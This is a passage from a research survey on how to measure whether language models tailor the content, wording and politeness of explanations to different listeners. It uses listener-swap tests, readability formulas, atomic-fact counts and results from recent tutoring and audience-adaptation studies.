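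Deleting a cue removes information but also shortens the prompt, and the model may react to the change in length. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a neater alternative, replacing a record about the user with a similar record from somebody else. In the antibiotics example, "I am a pharmacist" might become "I am an accountant". Good matches aren't always available, so the results apply only to records that have one.

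### What newer tutoring studies add

Newer work has also found weak adaptation in a more recent model than Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which date from 2024. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 2,000 short descriptions of learners and asked it to plan five activities for each. They scored its choices, such as how much support to give, against tables based on theories of learning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model beat random choices by 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the type of choice.

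The researchers also checked whether the model could identify the cues. In a sample of 200 descriptions, it identified what the learner already knew, and whether they were studying alone, with a guide or with others, about 98% of the time. Yet it beat chance by the least when choosing the amount of support, which depended on just these two things, so it seems to have recognized the cues without making much use of them. The model identified the learner's stage of progress in only 38.5% of cases, but a simple word-counting classifier did about as badly, so the descriptions themselves were probably unclear. It isn't a failure to adapt when the prompt doesn't contain a readable cue.

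A higher score on such a test doesn't guarantee better teaching either. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make higher-scoring choices. On the 30 cases where Gemini had scored lowest, the trained model's plans averaged 0.42, up from 0.05 for Gemini's, but educators' ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The trained model repeated the same choices in all five activities, and in a further 200 cases it assigned every learner the same kind of thinking task, whatever they knew. Its descriptions of the activities had also become more generic, which may account for some of the fall in ratings. The researchers recommend pairing cases that differ in one fact about the learner and scoring how the tutor's choice changes, which is in effect a listener-swap test.

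*MUSE* (2026) tests whether AI tutors support a student's own approach to a programming problem that has several solutions. When the student's idea was correct, three models supported it 12 to 20 percentage points more often if they first asked about it. Asking didn't reliably help when the student's reasoning was wrong, which is arguably when a student most needs the tutor to adapt.

Direct tests remain uncommon. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that only 14 used an explicit estimate of the learner's state to choose what the tutor did. They argue that researchers should test whether changing that state changes the tutor's action, rather than assume that a tutor will use the information it has about a learner.

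### Giving each listener the other's answer

A cross-matching test keeps the answers fixed and varies who reads them. Some novices read the answer written for novices and others read the answer written for experts, and the researcher divides the experts in the same way. Everyone then takes a quiz or does a task that shows what they understood. Let U be a listener's understanding, N a novice and E an expert, and let a_N and a_E be the answers written for them. The score is

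> [U_N(a_N) − U_N(a_E)] + [U_E(a_E) − U_E(a_N)]

The brackets show how much the novice and the expert each gain from reading their own answer instead of the other one. A clearly positive total counts as adaptation. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Understanding out of 10 (invented) | Tailored answers | One answer better for both |
|---|---|---|
| Novice reads the novice's answer | 7 | 6 |
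| Novice reads the expert's answer | 3 | 5 |
| Expert reads the expert's answer | 8 | 6 |
| Expert reads the novice's answer | 5 | 7 |
| Score | (7 − 3) + (8 − 5) = 7 | (6 − 5) + (6 − 7) = 0 |

In the right-hand column, both readers understand one more point from the answer written for the novice, perhaps because it is clearer. If a study had tested only novices, this result would have looked like tailoring.

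The formula cancels everything except the match between reader and answer. Suppose a reader's understanding is the sum of their general ability, the overall quality of the answer (q_N or q_E), and a bonus *m* when the answer was written for that reader. Ability cancels within each bracket because the same kind of reader appears on both sides of the minus sign. The brackets then become q_N − q_E + *m* and q_E − q_N + *m*, which add up to 2*m*. In the tailored example, *m* is 3.5.

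The total can be high even when only one reader benefits. If the novice scored 9 and 2 while the expert scored 6 with both answers, the total would again be 7, so researchers should report both brackets. They also need a quiz hard enough for the experts. A pharmacist would get full marks on "Do antibiotics kill viruses?" after reading either answer, and the expert's bracket would be zero however good the tailoring was. Each participant should read only one version, since what they learn from the first would help them with the second. Researchers should also remove the greetings, because a child might give up on an answer that begins "As a pharmacist".

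Studies with LLM judges have come close to this design. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, judges ranked texts from 14 versions of the systems for each audience, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores with zero as the average. The texts for patients scored +6.27 when the judges ranked them for patients and −4.88 when they ranked them for data scientists, which is good evidence that the judges thought the texts suited patients much better. The 15 human participants rated only the texts for their own group, so we can't tell from their ratings how they would have rated another group's texts.

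In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed what a model evaluator knew about the user. Seven assistants answered questions with and without a user profile that covered things like age, schooling and use of AI. When the evaluator didn't see the profile, it preferred the answer written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When it saw the user's real profile, this fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift, so more than half of it depended on having the right profile. The assistants apparently adapted to their users to some extent, but the evaluator still preferred the generic answers slightly more often.

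These judges gave preferences, but the formula requires a measure of understanding. A language model is a poor substitute for a novice reader because it already knows the subject. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests simulated students who are supposed to hold a particular mathematical misconception. A faithful simulation should correct itself mainly when the feedback addresses that misconception. The paper describes a failure in which the model corrects itself whatever the feedback addresses, because it solves the problem again using knowledge the student shouldn't have. A model playing a ten-year-old might likewise use knowledge a child lacks to understand the answer about ribosomes perfectly, which would make well-tailored answers look generic.

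Models don't always predict preferences well either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges tried to predict whether real users would be satisfied with personalized research reports, and did no better than a rule that always guesses the most common outcome. Hong and colleagues had more success with an evaluator they trained on real users' choices. Given the user's profile, it picked the user's preferred answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 82.7% for human annotators. Such an evaluator may be good enough to predict which answer a pharmacist would choose, but the pharmacist might choose the one with the compliment even if it is no easier to understand. Measuring understanding therefore still requires real readers.

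## Measuring informational depth apart from wording and politeness

After a listener-swap test, a researcher has two answers and still has to work out how they differ. Here are two possible answers to the question of why antibiotics don't cure a cold:

> A. Antibiotics do not work on colds. They work only on bacteria, and colds come from viruses.

> B. Thank you for this great question. As a pharmacist, you will appreciate that antibiotics are ineffective against colds. They act exclusively on bacteria, but the etiology of colds is viral.

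B is nearly twice as long as A, friendlier and more formal ("etiology" is the medical word for cause). But everything in B about colds and antibiotics is already in A. To detect this in thousands of answers, a researcher needs separate measures of wording, content and manner.

### Wording

The best-known readability formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

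> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A has 16 words, 2 sentences and 26 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.625 − 15.59, or 6.7. B's grade is 9.9. The older Flesch Reading Ease score combines the same two ratios, but a higher score means easier text: 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

Politeness affects these scores. If the researcher deletes the thanks and the clause about the pharmacist, B's grade rises from 9.9 to 12.7, because the deleted text was short and made mostly of short words. A model that puts a friendly sentence in front of a difficult explanation can therefore seem to have simplified it. Researchers should delete acknowledgments before they measure readability.

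The formula also does not measure meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a children's summary about a wind-power device that imitates the leaves of a cottonwood tree. The summary scored 16.5, the level of a college graduate, probably because of long words such as "harvesting" and "electricity". A medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid scored only 10.0, helped by short acronyms such as "GCDC" and "SPE".

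Another approach is to count unfamiliar words. The Dale-Chall list contains about 3,000 familiar English words, and Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, use the share of words that are not on it as their measure of jargon. In A, these are "antibiotics", "bacteria" and "viruses", or 19% of the words. In B the share is 27%, but that includes "appreciate", which isn't jargon. The full Dale-Chall score combines this share with sentence length:

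> score = 0.1579 × (percentage of words off the list) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences)

The standard version adds 3.6365 when more than 5% of the words are off the list.

Cachola and her colleagues compared eight formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The Dale-Chall score did best, at 0.37. Five language models that rated the same summaries reached 0.45 to 0.56. The summaries covered only ten papers, so the order of the formulas might change in a larger study, but none of the formulas looks like an adequate substitute for a reader. Even a better formula could only predict difficulty. *Readability Research* (2021) points out that such formulas don't measure how well anybody reads the text.

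### Content

To count information instead of words, researchers split a text into atomic facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A splits into three:

1. Antibiotics do not work on colds.
2. Antibiotics work only on bacteria.
3. Colds come from viruses.

B contains the same three facts. The researcher should again delete the acknowledgments first, because a program might otherwise list "The question is great" as a fact.

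Min and colleagues measured the accuracy of biographies written by language models. A language model split each biography into individual facts, people corrected the result, and other people checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 4.4 facts per sentence. The score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. A biography with only three safe facts could score 100%, so the number of correct facts is a more useful measure of depth. Counting false facts too would let a model seem more informative by making things up.

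Min and colleagues also gave every fact equal weight, which is a reasonable simplification for biographies but a more serious problem for explanations. In an explanation of why penicillin doesn't cure a cold, saying that Alexander Fleming discovered it would count as much as saying that it stops bacteria from building cell walls, although only the second helps explain why.

The count depends heavily on how the text is split into facts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on the same biographies and got from 20.0 to 42.3 supported facts per biography. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's "suspenseful and thrilling films", only the method with the highest count treated the two adjectives as separate facts. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to affect the splitting more than the wording of the instructions did, so researchers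 who want comparable counts should keep both the same.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, extracted 5,198 facts from 200 long answers with one method and 10,686 with another. In their example, the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments, could be one fact or three, depending on whether the date and the exclusion count separately. Their own method counts the population as the core fact and each qualification as another unit, then removes duplicates. Otherwise, in a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won with Corinthians, the fact that he played for the club would count twice.

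Facts can also overlap without being duplicates, which *DecMetrics* (2025) raises as a problem with simple counts. The first fact in A follows from the other two for anyone who knows that viruses aren't bacteria.

Automatic splitting is usually faithful to the text, but it can leave things out. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 facts by hand and found that 409 were faithful to the original answers and 397 made sense on their own. The splitting had missed only three facts. *ReqGenX* (2026) reports larger losses with software requirements documents. The facts covered 88.8–93.5% of the source text in the best-preserved collection but only 75.6–87.2% in the next, although most of the models tested added very little unsupported content. If a method misses a tenth of each answer, two answers with the same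 content may appear to differ.

LLM judges can look for these errors, but only roughly. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a judge's scores correlated at 0.60 with people's ratings of fact quality and at 0.68 with their counts of missing facts. A sample is therefore still worth checking by hand.

Counts can also hide a change in content. An answer for a child and an answer for a pharmacist might each contain ten facts and have none in common. To find out, a researcher can check which facts in one answer are entailed by the other, meaning that they must be true if the other answer is true. The researcher splits both answers and calculates two shares:

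> kept = facts in the first answer that the second entails ÷ all facts in the first
>
> new = facts in the second answer that the first does not entail ÷ all facts in the second

If A is the first answer and B the second, the share kept is 3/3 and the share new is 0/3.

*MiniCheck* (2024) tested models that judge whether a document supports a claim. Splitting the claims into facts first did not consistently improve accuracy, and it took two to four times as long. In a listener-swap test, the reason to split answers is to find out which facts changed. Comparing vocabularies would take less work, and *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates the overlap between explanations in roughly this way. But a synonym can then look like new information, as "etiology" might in B.

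Informational depth also includes how much knowledge an answer assumes. One way to estimate this is to count the technical terms the answer never explains. Cachola and her colleagues describe a summary that mentions acute respiratory distress syndrome but adds that it is "a very serious lung disease", so that term wouldn't count. "GCDC" would count, because the medical abstract gives the acid's full name without explaining what the acid is. Which terms to include depends on the listener, since "bacteria" may be new to a ten-year-old but not to a pharmacist.

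Answers to "why" questions can also differ in the kind of explanation they give. A mechanistic explanation describes how something happens, and a functional one describes what it is for. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a plant shedding pollen because the tips of its anthers dry out (mechanism) or to reproduce (function). They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, label each explanation as mechanistic or functional.

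Labeling whether an explanation is mechanistic is useful because children often favor explanations by purpose, but the result depends heavily on the subject. Around 90% of the explanations on scientific and technical subjects were mechanistic, compared with roughly 30% on subjects such as history and law, so researchers should compare answers to the same questions. The label also doesn't measure depth, since "germs make you ill" and a page on ribosomes are both mechanistic.

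### Why longer answers may contain less

Length is an unreliable measure of depth because both adding facts and simplifying a text can make it longer. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, study the definitions, explanations and clarifications that editors add when they simplify news articles. One article mentioned that scientists can sometimes tell whether a mummy's arteries had hardened. The version for younger readers left out the hardening but added, "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body."

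Srikanth and Li used a program to find sentences in simplified articles that had no match in the originals. People then checked 4,178 of these sentences and confirmed that 1,299, or 31%, contained new content. Most of the rest had no new content despite the lack of a match, which is another reason not to treat new wording as new information. The confirmed additions ranged from definitions that could go into almost any article to conclusions that made sense only in the article where they appeared.

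Panigrahi and August describe two versions of an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one meant to be more advanced than the other. The version meant to be more advanced was longer but had less jargon and fewer atomic facts, partly because it explained in simple language what the other version meant by "meta-reason". In their study, length generally rose with the intended level, but jargon and the number of facts often did not.

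A definition can also be an atomic fact, so simplifying an answer may raise its fact count as well as its length. Adding "An artery is a tube" for a child is content adaptation, but it makes the answer easier rather than deeper. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, treat such additions as answers to questions the reader might have asked. The sentence about arteries answers "What is an artery?", whereas a sentence about how arteries harden would answer "How does that happen?" Researchers could count these two kinds of fact separately.

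People may take length as a sign of depth too. Joshi and colleagues asked people what level of education an explanation seemed to suit, and compared their judgments with seven automatic measures. The best predictor was estimated reading time, which was calculated as 14.69 milliseconds per character and was therefore a measure of length. Its correlation ratio was 0.511, compared with 0.425 for Reading Ease and 0.324 for the Dale-Chall score. This ratio is 0 when a measure has the same average at every level and 1 when the level accounts for all of its variation. The result doesn't prove that length influenced the judgments, because the longer explanations also tended to use harder words.

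### Manner

Most automatic measures of politeness descend from the work of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They took requests that people had made to each other on Wikipedia and on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Five people rated the politeness of each of nearly 11,000 requests. The researchers then looked for 20 kinds of marker in the Wikipedia requests and calculated the average rating of the requests that contained each one. A score of 0 is average, and a positive score means more polite:

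| Marker | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate..." | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far..." | 0.78 |
| "Please" within a sentence | "Could you please..." | 0.49 |
| Hedge | "I suggest..." | 0.14 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not..." | −0.30 |
| Emphasis on fact | "In fact..." | −0.38 |

A program can score an answer's politeness by counting matches with a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that mark politeness. This is easy to check but takes little account of context. Because "appreciate" is a gratitude marker, a program might count "you will appreciate that antibiotics are ineffective" as thanks.

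A classifier learns from rated examples how to weigh the words and markers together. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained one to separate the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. On Wikipedia it was right 83.8% of the time, close to people's 86.7%. The accuracy of the Wikipedia classifier fell to 67.5% on Stack Exchange, compared with 80.9% for people and 50% for guessing. These tests left out the middle half of the requests, where people agreed least.

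The classifier may do even worse on explanations than on Stack Exchange requests, because explanations are less like Wikipedia requests. A request imposes on the other person, and many of the politeness markers soften that imposition. An explanation that begins "In fact" isn't rude in the way that a request beginning with those words is. Anyone who uses the classifier on chatbots' answers should first test it on answers that people have rated for politeness.

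Counting explicit mentions of the listener is simpler, because a program can search for the role given in the prompt and for phrases such as "since you are". Counting every "you" would be misleading, because "see a doctor if you feel worse" could be addressed to anyone.

Researchers can also try to keep acknowledgments out of the answers. Joshi and colleagues told their models not to add "greetings or ornamental words". This makes the content easier to compare, but it hides how much the models would have signaled on their own. Content and manner may also be connected. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes models of human speech in which politeness comes from a tradeoff between being accurate and making the listener feel good. Measuring both content and manner would show whether a friendlier answer leaves something out.

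### Scoring three answers

Now suppose that the model gives a third answer:

> C. Antibiotics do not work on colds. Colds come from viruses, which have no cell walls. Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls.

This table shows hand-scored results for all three answers. The measures of wording include the acknowledgments, and the count of technical terms covers those that might be new to a ten-year-old.

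| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 16 | 30 | 22 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 6.7 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Words off the Dale-Chall list | 19% | 27% | 18% |
| Politeness markers | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions of the listener | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical terms left unexplained | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Atomic facts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Facts kept from A | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Facts not in A | – | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
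| Kind of explanation | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |

B differs from A in readability and politeness but states the same facts. C hardly differs from A in readability, but it drops the general statement that antibiotics work only on bacteria and adds two facts about cell walls. The words "cell" and "wall" are on the Dale-Chall list, so the most technical idea in the three answers doesn't count as jargon. Someone who looked only at readability would probably guess that B was written for a pharmacist and C for a child.

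The fact count alone is not much better, because it rises by only one from A to C even though half of C's facts are new. The entailment check shows the change most clearly, but it can't show whether the new facts are useful. A pharmacist already knows how penicillin works, so C may suit a biology student better.

### A minimum set of measures

A study that claims to show content adaptation, or the lack of it, should report at least these measures for each pair of answers:

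1. The shares of facts kept and new, after deleting acknowledgments, with definitions counted separately from other facts.
2. The number of technical terms left unexplained, based on a list that suits the listener.
3. The share of words off the Dale-Chall list, also after deleting acknowledgments.
4. The numbers of politeness markers and mentions of the listener in the full answer, with hedges counted separately, since some express real doubt.
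5. The length of the answer before and after deleting acknowledgments.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is useful mainly for comparison with older studies, and the kind of explanation matters only for some "why" questions. Researchers also need a baseline, which they can get by applying the same measures to repeated answers to one listener.

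## What changes when the model is told who is listening

Adapting to an audience is easiest for a model when the prompt names it, as in "Explain this to a ten-year-old", because the model doesn't have to work out who is listening. Naming the audience reliably changes the length of an answer. It also reliably changes the vocabulary when the audiences are very different, such as a child and a college student, but much less reliably when they are similar. Answers for more advanced readers usually contain more facts, though exceptions are common at every level.

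Models used to be much worse at adapting to a specified audience. Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Know Your Audience*, found that ChatGPT's science answers had an average Reading Ease score of 17.3 when the prompt specified an 11-year-old and 17.5 when it specified someone of 22 or 23. Both scores indicate text suitable for college graduates. Across the four models they tested, only about 15% of answers fell in the recommended range for the audience. Later studies found more encouraging results, and the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which are well ahead of the ones in those studies, may do better still.

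### Five versions of a scientific answer

Panigrahi and August tested 2025 models on 98 research questions in biology, biophysics, computer science, photonics and physics. One question asked what progress scientists had made in trapping and controlling multiple nanoparticles. Each question came with an expert's report, which the model had to turn into five answers, one each for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher.

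Panigrahi and August expected each version to have a larger share of jargon, more atomic facts and more characters than the version before it. They based this on a study in which 16 people, mostly from science and technology, explored unfamiliar topics with a chatbot that had a slider for complexity. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter answers. With an ordinary chatbot, seven of them typed the level they wanted into their follow-up questions.

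This table gives the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at every step from college student to senior researcher. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
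| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

In Panigrahi and August's main result, the best model for jargon changed it in the right direction on only 46% of questions, and information on only 33%. A question counts only if all four steps between levels go the right way. Five answers can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and only one of these rises at every step, so a model that ignored the audience would succeed on about 0.8% of questions. The 46% is about 55 times that, and even GPT-5.1's 5% for jargon is six times the chance rate.

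The results for single steps give a better idea of how well the models adapted. Here chance really is about 50%. The ranges cover all five rows of the previous table:

| Step | Jargon rose | Information rose |
|---|---|---|
| College student to junior PhD student | 88–100% | 72–82% |
| Junior to senior PhD student | 54–89% | 74–84% |
| Senior PhD student to postdoctoral researcher | 51–78% | 57–79% |
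| Postdoctoral to senior researcher | 28–77% | 69–84% |

The number of facts rose at about 76% of steps on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, it rose at about 81%. At that rate, four steps in a row would all go right 43% of the time, which is the figure in the first table. So the model usually moved in the right direction, but a run of four steps often contained a mistake. This supports the adaptation hypothesis to a degree, though Panigrahi and August counted the facts without comparing them between versions, so we can't tell which facts the models added or dropped.

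By contrast, every model's use of jargon clearly separated the college student from the junior PhD student, but the differences between later listeners were much less consistent. GPT-5.1 used a smaller share of jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoctoral researcher on more than 70% of questions, too often to be luck. This is possibly because its answers for the senior researcher were almost always longer. A longer answer can contain more technical terms but a smaller share of them if the extra sentences are mostly ordinary words.

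Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. In one answer, GPT-5.1 wrote "achieving robust, high-titer expression in suitable production platforms" for the junior PhD student, and only "platform selection" at the corresponding point for the senior one. Panigrahi and August consider the second phrase simpler, and its words are more familiar. But it may assume more knowledge, because the reader has to know already what a platform is selected for. A senior researcher may also prefer an answer that skips the background, but that answer would lose points for containing fewer facts. And a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher may not need different answers.

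Audiences that are further apart make for a fairer test. Panigrahi and August repeated the experiment with a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. This table gives the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps, with the earlier result in brackets:

| Model | Jargon | Information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 18% (5%) | 51% (32%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 27% (13%) | 36% (14%) |
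| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% (33%) | 46% (43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 80% (46%) | 41% (33%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47% (18%) | 37% (24%) |

Every figure improved, and the gains in jargon were especially large for the two Claude versions and DeepSeek. Panigrahi and August describe GPT-5.1's 51% for information as close to chance, but this again confuses the chance of getting one step right, which is 50%, with the much lower chance of getting all four right. The models still had the most trouble separating the most expert audiences. Jargon rose from the child to the teenager on at least 98% of questions, but from the graduate student to the expert on only 37–93%, depending on the model. As Panigrahi and August acknowledge, the questions suited some of these audiences badly, since few children ask about topics such as optomechanical cooling.

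They also ran the original five levels on a larger set of 459 questions, with reports by Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of the experts'. GPT-5.1's success rate fell to 2% for jargon and 26% for information. The pattern was otherwise similar. Jargon rose on 86–100% of questions at the first step and 25–67% at the last.

The model wrote all five versions in response to a single prompt, which probably made the task easier than a real conversation because it could compare each answer with the ones it had already written. A chatbot that talks to a student today and a professor tomorrow can't make that comparison. The task was also harder in one way, because the model could use only information from the report and the question. It couldn't add a recent result that only a senior researcher would appreciate. A listener-swap test with a separate conversation for each reader would avoid both problems.

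### Three levels of schooling

Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for adults whose education had ended with elementary school, high school or graduate school. They then asked people playing the role of an educator to choose the level of education each answer suited, without knowing whom it was for. Three people judged each answer, and the majority view counted.

The majority chose the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They thought most of the answers suited someone with a high-school education, whoever GPT-4 had written them for. When the prompt didn't name an audience, GPT-4 used uncommon words at almost the same rate as in its high-school answers (50% and 49% of all words). It seems to have written at about a high-school level by default and adjusted too little in either direction for other readers.

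The researchers also collected web answers to 40 of the questions, and participants matched 79% of these to the intended level. With 120 answers (40 questions at three levels), the margin of error is about seven points, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. But the sources had very different styles. The elementary answers came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the high-school answers from blogs and general web pages, and the graduate answers from journals and research papers. A participant could recognize a journal extract without considering its facts. The 79% is a reasonable standard for what someone with a search engine can achieve, but it doesn't prove that people adapt the content better than GPT-4 does.

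Participants thought some of the answers GPT-4 wrote for high-school or graduate readers were better suited to elementary school. Joshi and colleagues found that the questions behind these answers tended to resemble posts on "Explain Like I'm Five". They suggest that GPT-4 may oversimplify its answer to a question if it has mostly seen simple answers to similar ones. The participants may also have been judging the question, since "Why do countries have flags?" sounds like an elementary-school question however advanced the answer is.

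In their other study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults with these levels of education whether they learned anything from the answers. The graduate participants had studied either physics or psychology. The study covered 40 questions and used only those GPT-4 answers that the "educators" had matched to the intended level. It went as follows:

1. The participant reads a version chosen at random and says whether it introduces a concept they didn't know.
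2. If it doesn't, they get the next more advanced version.
3. If it does, they say whether the new concept connects to something they already know.
4. If it connects, the answer counts as informative. If not, they get the next simpler version.

Participants with a graduate degree in physics got an answer that was both informative and written for their level on only 19% of questions. On average across all groups, GPT-4's answers were about 20% less informative, in relative terms, than the answers from the web. This shortfall was worst for people with graduate degrees.

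A physicist who already knows why the sky is blue can't learn it from any answer, so the 19% partly reflects the choice of questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because answers from the web did better on the same questions. Participants reported what was new to them, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. Both studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now.

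### Vocabulary and reading level

Automatic measures suggest that GPT-4 did respond to the three levels of schooling. These are its averages over the full set of more than 13,000 questions:

| Measure | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
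| Mechanistic explanations | 55% | 57% | 64% |

Everything changed in the expected direction, including the kind of explanation. The answers for people who had left school after the elementary grades were easier than the others but still far too hard. Their Reading Ease score of 53.8 corresponds to grades 10 to 12 on the conversion table that Rooein and colleagues use, and the other scores, 45.5 and 34.7, correspond to college.

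Joshi and colleagues emphasize how much the levels overlapped, but the overlap is weak evidence that GPT-4 failed to adapt. The Reading Ease scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points at each level. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen elementary answer would be easier to read than a randomly chosen high-school answer only about two-thirds of the time. Those answers would usually be to different questions, though, and explaining photosynthesis takes longer words than explaining flags, whoever the reader is. The three answers to any one question may differ much more consistently. The excessive difficulty of the elementary answers is a more serious criticism.

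GPT-4 was not the best of the four models on this measure. The score for Llama-3.2-3B, a far smaller model, fell from 60.9 for elementary readers to 34.6 for graduates, and the score for Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 57.6 to 30.7. A small model derived from DeepSeek R1 hardly changed, with scores of 34.4, 34.6 and 31.0. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how far it will adjust its wording.

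Newer models also have trouble writing at a requested reading level. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash for passages on topics such as marine ecosystems and ancient trade routes. They requested five levels of difficulty, each defined by a range of school grades such as 6 to 8. The passages fell within the requested range in 21–32% of cases. Numerical targets may have been harder for the models to meet than a named audience such as "a ten-year-old".

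In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had a program measure each text's reading level and send the text back to a model for small edits until it reached the target range. This worked in 92.5–98.8% of cases, usually within two rounds. The program rejected edits that lost too many of the original names, numbers and keywords, and the final texts scored 0.92–0.93 out of 1 for keeping them. This check could miss facts that the model altered without removing a keyword. Even so, the experiment suggests that a text's reading level can change considerably while most of the information stays the same.

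Whether the wording changes for a sensible reason also matters. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), Fuentes and Mueller added statements such as "For reference, I'm a child" to questions about 20 occupations. They tested two small Gemma 2 models and one small Llama 3 model. The reading level of the answers changed with the user's age and education but was largely unaffected by race or gender. That is roughly what we would want, because a child probably knows less about accounting than an adult, whereas race is no guide to what someone knows about it. But the reading level also changed when users said they had a high or low income, so the models seem to have treated income as a sign of what someone can understand.

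### Naming a profession

A job title tells the model more about what somebody knows than an age or a school grade does, but it can be harder to use. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, some systems wrote disease-risk explanations from a single prompt that only named the audience, using Qwen3.6 or Gemma 4, both released in 2026. Patients were not supposed to get the raw values, but Qwen3.6 only partly left them out. Gemma 4 barely left them out at all, scoring 0.972 for its use of the values with patients and 1.000 with clinicians. It also wrote more simply for data scientists (grade 8.5) than for patients (grade 10.4).

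The single prompt worked much better for data scientists. Single prompts that named this audience took the top two places in the LLM judges' ranking for it, ahead of the more elaborate system with separate planning and reviewing roles. Qwen3.6 wrote an average of 269 words for data scientists and 162 for patients. The prompt probably worked better for data scientists because the generic explanations already included nearly all the raw values they want, so the model only had to keep those values and add detail. Adapting to a patient meant leaving out information that the model would normally include.

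Telling Qwen3.6 that the reader was a patient wasn't enough to make it leave the values out. It was capable of doing so, since it also wrote the patient texts in the more elaborate system, and those contained no values. A user who wants a simpler answer may get a better one by saying what to omit as well as who will read it.

*Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth, 2026) also found that describing the audience works better than just naming it. The paper tested three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on writing explanations for eleven groups, including philosophers, chemists and game developers. A classifier trained on answers from each group's Stack Exchange forum scored the explanations. When the prompt named only the group, the classifier gave the intended group an average probability of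 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model, compared with 0.09 for random guessing. Adding ten typical attributes of the group to the prompt, five about style and five about knowledge, raised this to 0.19–0.41.

Fichtel and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes in order to push the text in a certain direction. They compared an earlier steering method with a new one based on the attributes, which they also included in the prompt. Three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers rated explanations aimed at their own profession on a scale from 1 to 5:

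| Method | Tailored to the group | Plausible | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the group in the prompt | 3.12 | **4.56** | **4.03** |
| Earlier steering method | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| Attributes in the prompt and steering | **4.17** | 3.87 | 3.64 |

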